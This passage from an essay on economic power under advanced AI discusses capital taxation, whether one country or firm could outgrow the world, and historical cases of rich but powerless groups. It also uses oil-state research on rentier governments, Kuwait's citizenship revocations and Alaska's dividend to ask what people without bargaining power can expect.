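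Albrecht also thinks the proposed tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax, then under a 50% tax they will fund only machines that earn at least 10% before tax. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop people from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of saving it. This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but it weakens as wages become a smaller part of their income, because the government can pay them the revenue from the tax.

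The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepted that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but doubted several unstated ones. He saw no reason to assume that property rights would last, or that humans would remain the main owners of capital. He expected that AI systems, if they could own property, would out-invest people, so the heirs of today's rich would lose out too.

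Mowshowitz does not think inequality is bad in itself. He would happily take a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies. He agrees, though, that enough wealth soon becomes power. He also notes that in such a rich world a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. After the 30 years in the example above, doubling everyone else's income would take only about 1% of the controllers' income. But he doubts that voters without economic or military power could impose even a small tax on owners who refused to pay.

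### One country against the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the case of φ = 1 to whole economies. If machines can do all the work, a country can use its output to add more machine labour, which produces more output, so a larger economy could grow faster. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. If AI did, and countries neither traded nor copied one another, the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

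Trade makes it harder for a leading country to keep growing faster than the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and grow faster as a bloc. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would rise to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

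Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the largest economy would still be the largest. With output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover.

A stronger objection is that followers can copy the leader. They can take apart a robot they have bought, hire away people who know how it works, or train their own AI on the answers of a better one. Suppose two economies grow at the same rate, but the smaller one also copies enough each year to close a tenth of the gap. If it started at half the leader's size, it would reach about 82% in ten years.

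In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. That would mean blocking sales its own companies want to make. Forethought thinks a group of allies might do this by extending their controls on chip exports, or a small group might do it after seizing power. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets.

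Members of a winning bloc would also have to worry about one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology or binding agreement might prevent this.

A single company would find it harder still. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which owns about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its capital every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. Forethought first estimated that capital would take about a year to double once AI matched human abilities, though it later considered faster doubling more plausible. A government would also have strong reasons to stop the company before it got that far.

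### From money to influence and force

Wealth first gives an AI company an advantage in research, because it buys computing power. Companies use most of that power to try out ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. A company with more chips can test more ideas and run more AI systems that help its researchers think of them.

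An AI company can also use its newest model before outsiders can. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The mathematics is harmless, but a company could also use a private model to find security flaws, trade shares or plan a lobbying campaign. Suppose the controllers have nine times as much computing power as everyone else, and their private model does twice as much useful work with the same amount of computing power. Their advantage is then 18 to 1, and everyone else's chance of winning the lawsuit falls from 10% to about 5%.

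A company can gain influence by making others depend on it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme but unlikely case in which a few firms supply much of the world's mental work. They could then punish another firm by denying it essential software, or withdraw their services from an entire country, as workers do in a general strike. Carvalho also expects governments to draw such firms into their security services, which would give the firms' leaders a say in the use of force. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that a state with twice a rival's GDP could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

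An early lead in AI can stop growing for several reasons. A government can seize the leading company's data centres or cut off their electricity. The company's AI may also become excellent at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it would not by itself make the company's owners richer or more persuasive.

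### Leaders and followers in 2026

Some recent developments favour the leaders. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying subscribers within days, but kept its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, as 9to5Google reported that month. There are good safety reasons for such limits, but they also make it harder for rivals to catch up by training their own models on the leading models' answers.

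AI companies also report that their models are doing more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, though AI can't yet design a successor entirely by itself. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In September, Anthropic said Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But more code and more computing do not necessarily mean more progress.

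Followers have so far stayed fairly close. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its general index, with a score of 58. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. That gap is large, but the best score on the index had been only 53 three weeks earlier.

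The lead also changes hands quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best model for about a year after its release in March 2023. In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were tied for first on the index, and by the end of the month Anthropic led alone. These changes are good evidence against one company pulling away from its closest rivals, but weaker evidence that people outside those companies are catching up.

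Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI research already speeds itself up. They asked what would happen if a company's staff and computing power stayed fixed while its algorithms improved:

1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities by about 0.065 points.
2. For progress to accelerate by itself, that rise has to make research at least 1% more productive. One full point therefore has to make it about 15% more productive.
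3. Reports from AI engineers suggest that since coding agents appeared, one point has made research only about 9% more productive.

On these figures, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only about 0.6%. In the growth model, φ is still below 0, and progress would slow if the company stopped adding people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more like a straight line, because adding more AI agents to a problem leads to more waste and repetition. But steady progress would not rule out a later acceleration. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can begin to amplify one another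 before anyone sees progress speed up.

A leader could also extend its lead without such an acceleration in research, because better models bring in money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already, although AI companies still get most of their money from investors rather than customers. Whether this feedback widens the gap between companies depends on whom investors back, and so far they have put enormous sums into several competing companies.

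## What happened to rich groups and states that were weak

If the lead in AI kept growing, everyone else could be both rich and weak, as some groups and small states have been in the past. In the conflict model discussed earlier, the strong seize wealth when they would gain more from a fight than they would lose, and history gives some idea of when people have expected a net gain.

### The Osage and their oil

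The Osage Nation, a Native American people, owned the oil under their reservation in Oklahoma. They held it in common and divided the income into 2,229 shares called headrights, one for each member on the tribe's 1906 roll. By the mid-1920s one headright paid about $13,000 a year, roughly ten times an ordinary American wage. Oil companies drilled the wells and the federal government passed on the royalties, so a headright would keep paying whoever held it.

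White neighbours were best placed to take the Osages' wealth. County courts appointed guardians, mostly local lawyers and businessmen, for Osage adults whom officials judged, largely by ancestry, unable to manage money. From 1921 these adults could draw only $4,000 a year of their own income. One government study estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million from their accounts before 1925.

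The law also gave outsiders a motive for murder. An Osage under these restrictions could not sell a headright, but a non-Osage could inherit one. William Hale, a powerful local rancher, had a nephew married to an Osage woman, Mollie Kyle. Hale had her relatives killed so that their headrights would pass to her and eventually to her husband. At least 24 Osage people died violently or suspiciously between 1918 and 1931, and the true number may be far higher.

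Local officials did little to stop the killings. In 1925 Congress barred non-Osages from inheriting headrights from anyone with at least half Osage ancestry, and a year later the Supreme Court confirmed that the federal government could prosecute Hale's group. A jury convicted Hale in 1929.

The federal government had also managed the tribe's money badly. In 2011 it agreed to pay $380 million to end a long lawsuit, according to the Interior Department's *United States and Osage Tribe Announce $380 Million Settlement of Tribal Trust* (2011). The Justice Department described the settlement as compensation for losses to the tribe's trust funds and interest income, and none of it was for the murders.

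### The Jews of England

Jews came to England from Normandy after 1066, and some grew rich by lending money at interest, which the Church forbade Christians to do. The king protected them and could tax them as he liked. Anderson, Johnson and Koyama's *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (2017) describes this arrangement across medieval Europe. Contemporaries compared Jewish lenders to sponges that soaked up money from the population until the ruler squeezed it out.

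Henry III overtaxed England's Jews, taking a large part of their wealth in the 1240s and 1250s. His son Edward I banned them from lending at interest in 1275. By then Edward could borrow from Italian bankers, and the Jews could no longer offer him much.

Edward I could still gain from England's Jews by expelling them. In 1290 he wanted money from Parliament, where many members or their neighbours owed debts to Jews. He ordered all Jews to leave the country, and Parliament granted him a tax that raised more than £110,000, among the largest of the Middle Ages. Perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people left. The crown took their houses and the debts owed to them, and Jews could not live openly in England again until the 1650s. Religious hostility was also strong, and historians disagree about how much it mattered, but the timing is consistent with Edward having found a better source of revenue.

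### Uganda's Asians

Under British rule, people from South Asia ran much of Uganda's trade and cotton processing, partly because colonial rules disadvantaged Africans. By 1972 South Asians made up about 1% of the population and, by one common estimate, received a fifth of the national income.

Idi Amin, an army officer who had seized power in 1971, needed to reward his soldiers. In August 1972 he gave Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave. Many Ugandans welcomed the order, since they resented a minority that seemed to keep the best business for itself. The government took more than 5,000 businesses, farms and estates and handed many of them to soldiers and supporters. Many of the Asians held British passports, and Britain admitted about 27,000 of them but did not try to save their property.

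The new owners often couldn't run what they had received. By 1979 manufacturing output had fallen to about a third of its 1972 level, and later governments invited the Asian owners back and returned many properties. Being hard to replace had not protected the Asians. Amin either misjudged how hard it would be to replace them or cared more about keeping the army loyal.

### Kuwait

In 1990, Kuwait had about 2 million people, vast oil reserves and an army of about 16,000 soldiers. Neighboring Iraq had around a million soldiers and was deep in debt after eight years of war with Iran. It owed about $14 billion of that to Kuwait. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, wanted Kuwait to forgive the debt and accused it of pumping so much oil that prices fell.

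Iraq had claimed Kuwait in 1961, but Britain quickly sent troops and Iraq did not invade. In 1990 no foreign troops were there to stop an invasion, and Saddam apparently did not expect anyone to send an army afterwards. Iraqi forces conquered the country in about two days. A coalition led by the United States drove them out in early 1991, after a 100-hour ground war.

The retreating Iraqis set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and many Kuwaitis had died or disappeared during the occupation. But Kuwait regained its independence and much of its wealth. It had invested around $100 billion abroad, where Iraq couldn't reach the money, and its government in exile helped pay for the war. Iraq eventually paid $52.4 billion in compensation for the invasion, mostly to Kuwait.

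The coalition acted partly out of self-interest, because it did not want Saddam to control so much of the world's oil. It might not have fought for a poor country of the same size, though Saddam would also have had less reason to invade one.

### Groups that others could not replace

These four cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often rich and weak groups lose what they have. Four disasters among ten such groups would mean a 40% risk, but among a thousand the risk would be 0.4%. To learn what makes disaster more likely, researchers need to compare these cases with rich and weak groups that kept what they had.

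Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, studied violence between Hindus and Muslims in South Asia. Muslims dominated shipping across the Indian Ocean from about the eighth century to the seventeenth, because one of the world's largest textile markets was held in Mecca during the pilgrimage and non-Muslims could not enter the city. Hindu weavers in the ports needed Muslim traders to sell their cloth overseas. A mob could burn a trader's warehouse, but it could not take over his contacts in Arabia.

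Jha argues that such an advantage keeps the peace only if others can't easily copy or seize it, and if some of the gains reach them. Land, machines and money fail the first condition because people can take them. Muslim trade met the second condition because any Muslim, including a new convert, could join it, and competition kept traders from charging too much. He contrasts this with the South Asian traders of East Africa, whose business was harder for newcomers to enter.

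To test the idea, he compared medieval ports with other towns, using records of riots between 1850 and 1950. By then Europeans had controlled the sea trade for well over a century.

| Type of town | Number of towns | Had at least one riot | Average number of riots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medieval ports | 59 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Natural harbours that never became medieval ports | 53 | 17% | 0.9 |
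| Other towns | 476 | 42% | 1.1 |

Coastal geography could explain part of this, since towns with natural harbours but no medieval trade were also fairly peaceful. Some riots in small towns may also have gone unrecorded. Jha therefore looked at 248 better-documented towns and adjusted for location, past rulers and other differences. The medieval ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns, and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any.

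Being a port does not in itself seem to explain the peace. The thirteen medieval ports that had silted up by 1901 were about as peaceful as the rest, while ports of the colonial era were no more peaceful than other towns. The medieval ports were also poorer than other towns and more mixed in religion, which usually goes with more violence.

Muslim traders might still have chosen places that were already peaceful. To check, Jha used the old coastline to predict which towns would become ports. The results again suggested that medieval trade made a riot less likely, but most were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

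He thinks the effect lasted because people in the ports built habits and organisations around their trade. In Surat, a former port in western India, the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, still tend to work in businesses that many Hindus avoid, and they pay for clinics that others can use. Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, has a similar share of Muslims but grew up around a royal court, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same patrons. Riots there in 2002 killed more than 324 people. Even so, more than half of the medieval ports had at least one riot between 1850 and 1995.

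If being hard to replace protects a group, losing that advantage should put it in danger. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, found a case in Germany. Before the Reformation, which began in 1517, the Catholic ban on lending at interest left most of that business to Jews. Protestants were more tolerant of such lending and promoted schooling, so Jews gained new competitors in Protestant areas but mostly not in Catholic ones.

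Becker and Pascali collected records of killings and expulsions of Jews in 1,298 cities from 1300 to 1700. Before the Reformation, persecution followed similar trends in the cities that would become Protestant and those that would stay Catholic. Afterward, the chance that a city persecuted its Jews in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, a large change given that the average over the whole period was 13%.

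The shift was more than twice as large in cities that specialised in trade as in other cities, and cities where Jews had been moneylenders account for most of it. This suggests that economic competition contributed to the change, along with the influence of Martin Luther, who started the Reformation and wrote a vicious book calling for the expulsion of the Jews. His book mostly attacked Jews everywhere, whatever their work. But Becker and Pascali admit that his readers might have directed their anger at moneylenders in particular, so religion and competition are hard to separate completely.

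They also measured hostility through book titles, using a statistical method that picks out words common in anti-Jewish works. After the Reformation, the share of anti-Jewish titles rose by about 0.3 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. The average share was only 0.3%, so this was roughly a doubling.

### Bad harvests and weak rulers

A ruler who profits from a minority has a reason to protect it, but he may not be able to. In 1315 the French king let Jews return to France as moneylenders. Several disastrous harvests followed, and in 1320 a movement of poor people known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles and then massacred Jews across the south. The crown protected Jews where it could, but the massacres happened where its authority was weak.

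Anderson and colleagues tested whether this pattern was general. They gathered data on 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 (821 expulsions and 545 other attacks) and matched them with summer temperatures reconstructed from tree rings and other sources. Cold summers ruined harvests, and how a city treated its Jews could not affect the weather, so the weather works almost like an experiment.

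In an ordinary five-year period, a Jewish community had about a 2% chance of being persecuted. If the previous five years had been a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the chance rose to between 3% and 3.5%. The effect was strongest in weak states and on poor soil. Excluding the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497 from the data roughly halved the effect, but it remained statistically significant. In a further check, future temperatures did not predict persecution, as expected.

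The danger faded as states grew stronger and markets could move food to where it was scarce. Weather had no discernible effect on expulsions after 1600, according to the team's VoxEU summary of an earlier version of the work.

But a strong state protects a minority only if the people who run it want to. Edward I could expel every Jewish community from England at once because his kingdom was among the best organised in Europe.

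These datasets also allow a rough estimate of the risk. If every five-year period carried an independent 2% chance of persecution, a community would have had about a one-in-three chance of suffering at least one in a century. In the German data, the chance is about one in five, counting only centuries in which a city had Jewish residents. The first figure is probably too high, because persecutions came in waves. Both figures cover poor communities as well as rich ones, in a period when religious hatred was common, so they are an unreliable guide to the risk for any other group.

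### States that survived

Small rich countries have a much better recent record. Luxembourg has under 700,000 people, a tiny army and one of the highest average incomes in the world. Singapore, which became independent in 1965, has about 6 million people and almost no natural resources. Neither has lost its wealth to a larger neighbour since 1965.

Luxembourg and Singapore have survived in different ways. Germany occupied Luxembourg in both world wars, and the country regained its independence each time because stronger states defeated Germany. It has belonged to NATO since 1949. Singapore conscripts its young men and spends about 3% of its output on defence. Its leaders once compared it to a poisonous shrimp, small enough to swallow but painful to digest. They had reason not to rely only on protectors, since Japan had captured the island from Britain in 1942.

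Singapore's wealth may also be harder to take than Kuwait's, because it depends on skilled people and on foreign firms that could leave. But this protection has limits too, since Nazi Germany extracted a large share of the output of France, an advanced industrial economy, for four years.

Luxembourg and Singapore are also hand-picked, this time because they ended well. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal avoided this problem in *State Death* (2007) by counting all the states that had existed since 1816. Of roughly 200 states, 66 had ceased to exist, about 50 of them through violence, and nearly all of those before 1945. States caught between two rivals were in the most danger, since each rival feared that the other would take them first.

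Fazal credits much of the change after 1945 to a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular supported. Nuclear weapons and the growth of trade may also have helped, and it is hard to separate their effects. But states still seize pieces of territory, and Fazal argues that when they can't annex a country they sometimes replace its government instead. A country can therefore survive as a state while outsiders control its wealth. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a large state may still break the norm, and nobody can be sure the norm will last.

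### What kept wealth safe

Wealth was safest where its holders were hard to replace, had strong protectors, or lived under rules that constrained the powerful, though none of these protected it every time.

People who are hard to replace have something to withhold. Jha's *Trading for peace* adds that a mobile group can deter violence by credibly threatening to leave, while a settled group can deter it if it can withhold what it produces. The Osage could do neither, because they couldn't take the oil with them and others could extract it without their cooperation. Uganda's Asians had skills the country needed, but such skills only protect people from a ruler who cares about next year's output.

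Strong protectors saved Kuwait, but a protector is often best placed to take the group's wealth. Edward I was the official protector of England's Jews, and the guardians were supposed to look after the Osages' money. Protectors are more reliable when they gain more from the group's survival than they could by robbing it, and when someone else can stop them.

The laws that exposed the Osage to murder also show how much rules matter. Congress removed Hale's motive when it stopped most outsiders from inheriting headrights, although arrests soon followed, so it is hard to say how many lives the change itself saved. But rules usually protect the people who have a say in writing them. Magna Carta, which English barons forced on King John in 1215, limited the king's power over his subjects, and two of its clauses limited what the barons' widows and young heirs owed to Jewish lenders.

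In the worked example, the 990's income from the controllers' machines would be more like a headright than a merchant's network. The machines would go on producing no matter who received the money, so the 990 would have to rely on protectors and rules to protect that income.

The 990 are safer than these historical cases suggest, for two reasons. First, they are nearly everyone, whereas the Osage, the Jews of England and Uganda's Asians were small minorities. Their numbers help them as long as votes or cooperation still count. Second, the controllers would not be short of money, as the people who did the taking often were, like Saddam with his war debts or French peasants after a failed harvest.

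## Oil states as a test of prosperity without bargaining power

If AI did all the work, the 990 would live on income from machines that other people control. Citizens of several oil states already live similarly, on money from wells that their rulers control and few citizens help run. Their experience over several decades gives some idea of how much people in this position can expect to receive, and for how long.

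### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

Economists use "rent" to mean income well above what it costs to produce something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, defined a rentier state as one that receives large rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added that only a few people in such a state produce the rent, while most only distribute or use it.

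Giacomo Luciani and others developed this into a theory of why oil states are rarely democratic:

1. A government that lives on taxes needs its people to work and pay.
2. People who pay can demand a say in return. Historians have traced early parliaments in England and France to kings' attempts to raise taxes.
3. A ruler with enough oil income can leave his people untaxed, so he never has to make that bargain.

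Mahdavy also noted that such a ruler can afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents, as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. The political scientist John Waterbury questioned the second step, finding that heavy taxes in the Middle East provoked revolts but seldom demands for democracy.

### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this theory to AI and called the result the intelligence curse. They argue that governments and companies have two reasons to look after ordinary people. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that could do any job would remove the first reason. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would earn nothing back from schools or clinics and might stop paying for them.

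Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take similar shares from taxes on AI companies as a sign that the curse had begun. They expect it to be worse than the oil version, because AI doesn't run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers.

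Some critics think this puts too much weight on slow economic change, and that a small group would more likely take power through a coup, propaganda or lobbying. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier as people's work matters less, but they agreed that propaganda is a separate problem, which they had mentioned only in passing. They seem right about coups, since general strikes have helped defeat some of them.

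AI also may not earn much rent. Nobody can copy an oil field, but if many companies can offer equally good AI, competition will push its price down towards its cost. Most of the gain would then go to the people who use AI, and the rest would be too little to fund a government. The analogy therefore applies only if a few companies or governments keep control of the best systems, or of the chips and power plants that run them.

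Critics also doubt that the resource curse exists even for oil. Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two common examples, differ in too many ways for resources alone to explain their outcomes.

### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. After adjusting for income, religion and each country's earlier form of government, he found that countries that relied more on oil exports became less democratic. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995 lost about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and produces little rent.

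However, the countries with the most oil might be undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil. One way to check is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he made this comparison.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, built a much longer dataset, starting in 1800, to make that kind of comparison. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to decline in only eight of them and to increase in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

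Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and disputed this conclusion. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratised much more. Comparing an oil state only with its own past does not show how much more democratic it might have become without oil.

They also argued that most of those two centuries were barely relevant to the theory. No country earned even $100 per person a year from oil before 1918, and for decades afterwards foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to give them better terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The table shows the yearly chance that a country became a democracy before and after this change.

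| Oil income that counts as "with oil" | Period | Countries without oil | Countries with oil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over $100 per person | 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| Over $100 per person | 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 per person | 1940–1980 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| Over $500 per person | 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Small yearly differences add up. A country with a 3.51% chance of becoming a democracy each year has about a 51% chance of doing so within 20 years, but at 0.74% a year the chance is only 14%.

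When Andersen and Ross also compared countries with their own past, they still found a modest effect after about 1980. An extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 to 5 points out of 100 over five years, depending on the year they chose as the turning point. They think nationalisation explains the timing but say they cannot prove it.

If oil money helps dictators stay in power, they should become weaker as oil production falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* followed 36 countries whose production fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend.

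The pattern varies a lot by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without. Smith and Waldner argue that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They suspect that even there the curse is an illusion, because researchers can study only the small Gulf states that survived. Without oil, some of these states might have become provinces of a larger neighbour and never appeared in the data as dictatorships.

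In a review of the research, Ross (2015) still found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This is narrower than the claim that oil destroys democracy, and it is probably the safest one to apply to AI. It suggests that rulers who already answer to nobody would be harder to remove if AI income funded their governments. It gives less reason to expect that AI income alone would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

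### Rich without a vote

Rent-state theory leaves open whether people without bargaining power will be poor. A ruler who doesn't need to tax his people can ignore them or pay them to stay quiet.

The rulers of the Gulf monarchies have mostly shared oil wealth with their citizens. Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates pay no income tax on their wages. They get free schooling and health care, help with housing, and a good chance of a secure government job. These benefits have lasted for about half a century, even though voters have had little or no power to replace the government. This is evidence against the claim that powerless people must soon become poor.

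In Equatorial Guinea, on the west coast of Africa, by contrast, President Obiang's small circle kept most of the money from natural resources, and his son bought a $30 million mansion in California. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared the country with Oman, a Gulf monarchy. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the rate was still 109 in 2010, down from 263.

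Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during a communist-backed rebellion, and he built schools and clinics partly to win people over. Obiang faced no comparable mass movement. Two countries can't prove this, but it fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites facing a revolt will offer money if that is enough to stop it. On this account, Omanis had some bargaining power because of the harm they could do, rather than because of their work.

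The Arab protests of 2011 showed the same thing more quickly. After crowds brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia offered its people $130 billion in higher wages and unemployment benefits, according to Oil Change International's *Oil and Democracy Don't Mix*. That was about $7,000 per citizen. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then worth about $3,500, and free food. The Saudi king also promised 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police, so some of the money paid for repression.

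Citizens could not make the government keep up this generosity. Oil prices fell in 2014, and in 2018 Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% sales tax. In 2020 it tripled the tax and ended a monthly allowance for state employees, all without a vote. Saudis remained well off by world standards, but they had no say over how the government divided the losses.

### Losing citizenship in Kuwait

A Gulf government can also revoke a person's citizenship. Basir (2026), in *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees*, reported that Kuwait had stripped 71,059 people of citizenship between March 2024 and April 2026, not counting wives and descendants who lost theirs as a result. A UN expert also gave a figure of more than 70,000, according to Kayhan's *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of Prominent Shia Cleric, Five Activists*.

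The government revoked the citizenship of another 316 people in May and about 2,190 in June. It revoked the citizenship of 415 more in October, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). That makes about 74,000 in all, though this total may miss some smaller rounds. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026), so around one citizen in 20 has lost citizenship. The October group included a billionaire, Mahmoud Haidar.

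Officials describe the campaign as a review of fraudulent and dual citizenship. But the law also lets them act against people they consider a threat to the national interest, and Human Rights Watch said at least three cases looked political. The government has also cancelled citizenship it granted to wives as far back as 1987, so many of those affected are women who broke no law when they became Kuwaiti by marriage.

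People who lose Kuwaiti citizenship also lose their passports, their political rights and their claim to the benefits reserved for Kuwaitis. Kuwait requires new citizens to give up any other nationality, so many became stateless. Officials said that women who had gained citizenship by marriage could keep their social benefits, but in 2025 one of them told the news agency AFP that she had not received her pension for more than six months.

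Kuwait used to have the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf. The emir suspended it in May 2024, two months after the campaign began, and has since changed the citizenship law by decree.

Whatever the motive, the incentives are worrying. A government funded by taxes loses revenue when it expels someone who works, but one funded by oil saves the cost of that person's benefits and can share the money among fewer people. The same would be true of a society whose income came from AI. If the controllers removed 50 of the 990 from the list, output would not fall and each of the other 940 could receive about 5% more, so some of them might support the removal.

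### Democracies that found oil

Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found large oil fields in 1969. It has saved much of the income in a fund that was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025, or more than $350,000 per person. Politicians agreed in 2001 to spend only the fund's expected yearly return, which they now put at 3%. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages and purchases, so their government depends on their work as well as on oil.

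Norway fits a wider pattern. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, and less so for China. But Venezuela had held competitive elections for 40 years when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, and he used oil money to help build a much more authoritarian state.

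Alaska is the closest match to the 200 units because residents receive part of the state's oil wealth in cash. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to set up a fund, which has paid a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 oil prices were low and the state had a large deficit, so Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A family of four lost more than $4,000, whatever its income.

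A state senator and two former senators sued, arguing that the law already set a formula for the dividend. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that the dividend, like most other spending, needed the legislature's approval each year and was subject to the governor's veto. The formula remained in law, but the legislature and governor did not have to follow it.

Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. But paying it would have required deep cuts to public services or new taxes, and the legislature mostly refused. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, far below what the old formula would have given.

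So the right to vote didn't guarantee Alaskans a dividend cheque, but it let them argue about how to use the money and vote out politicians whose decisions they disliked. Much of what they lost in dividends paid for schools and roads and kept taxes low, which many of them also wanted. No Alaskan lost the right to future dividends by falling out of favour with the governor.

### What oil rulers still need

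Oil rulers depend on other people, including foreign buyers, in ways that owners of fully automated machines might not. Western sanctions roughly halved Iran's oil exports in 2012, and three years later its government accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Buyers rarely use this influence to help a ruler's own citizens, but they could. AI companies today also need customers, as well as chips that few factories can make. If machines could one day make everything their owners wanted, including more machines, the owners could do without customers.

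Small oil states also need protectors, which has sometimes helped their citizens. While Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, the exiled ruling family needed support at home and abroad, so it promised opposition leaders that it would restore the parliament it had closed in 1986. Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in 1992. AI controllers who had the strongest weapons in the world would have no reason to make such a promise.

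Rulers of oil states need workers too, though not many. In late 1978 striking Iranian oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, and the Shah fled the country in January 1979. The army also mattered, because it soon declared itself neutral instead of fighting on. Strikers at Venezuela's state oil company were less successful in 2002. Chávez fired about 18,000 of them, brought in replacements and gained tighter control of the oil money.

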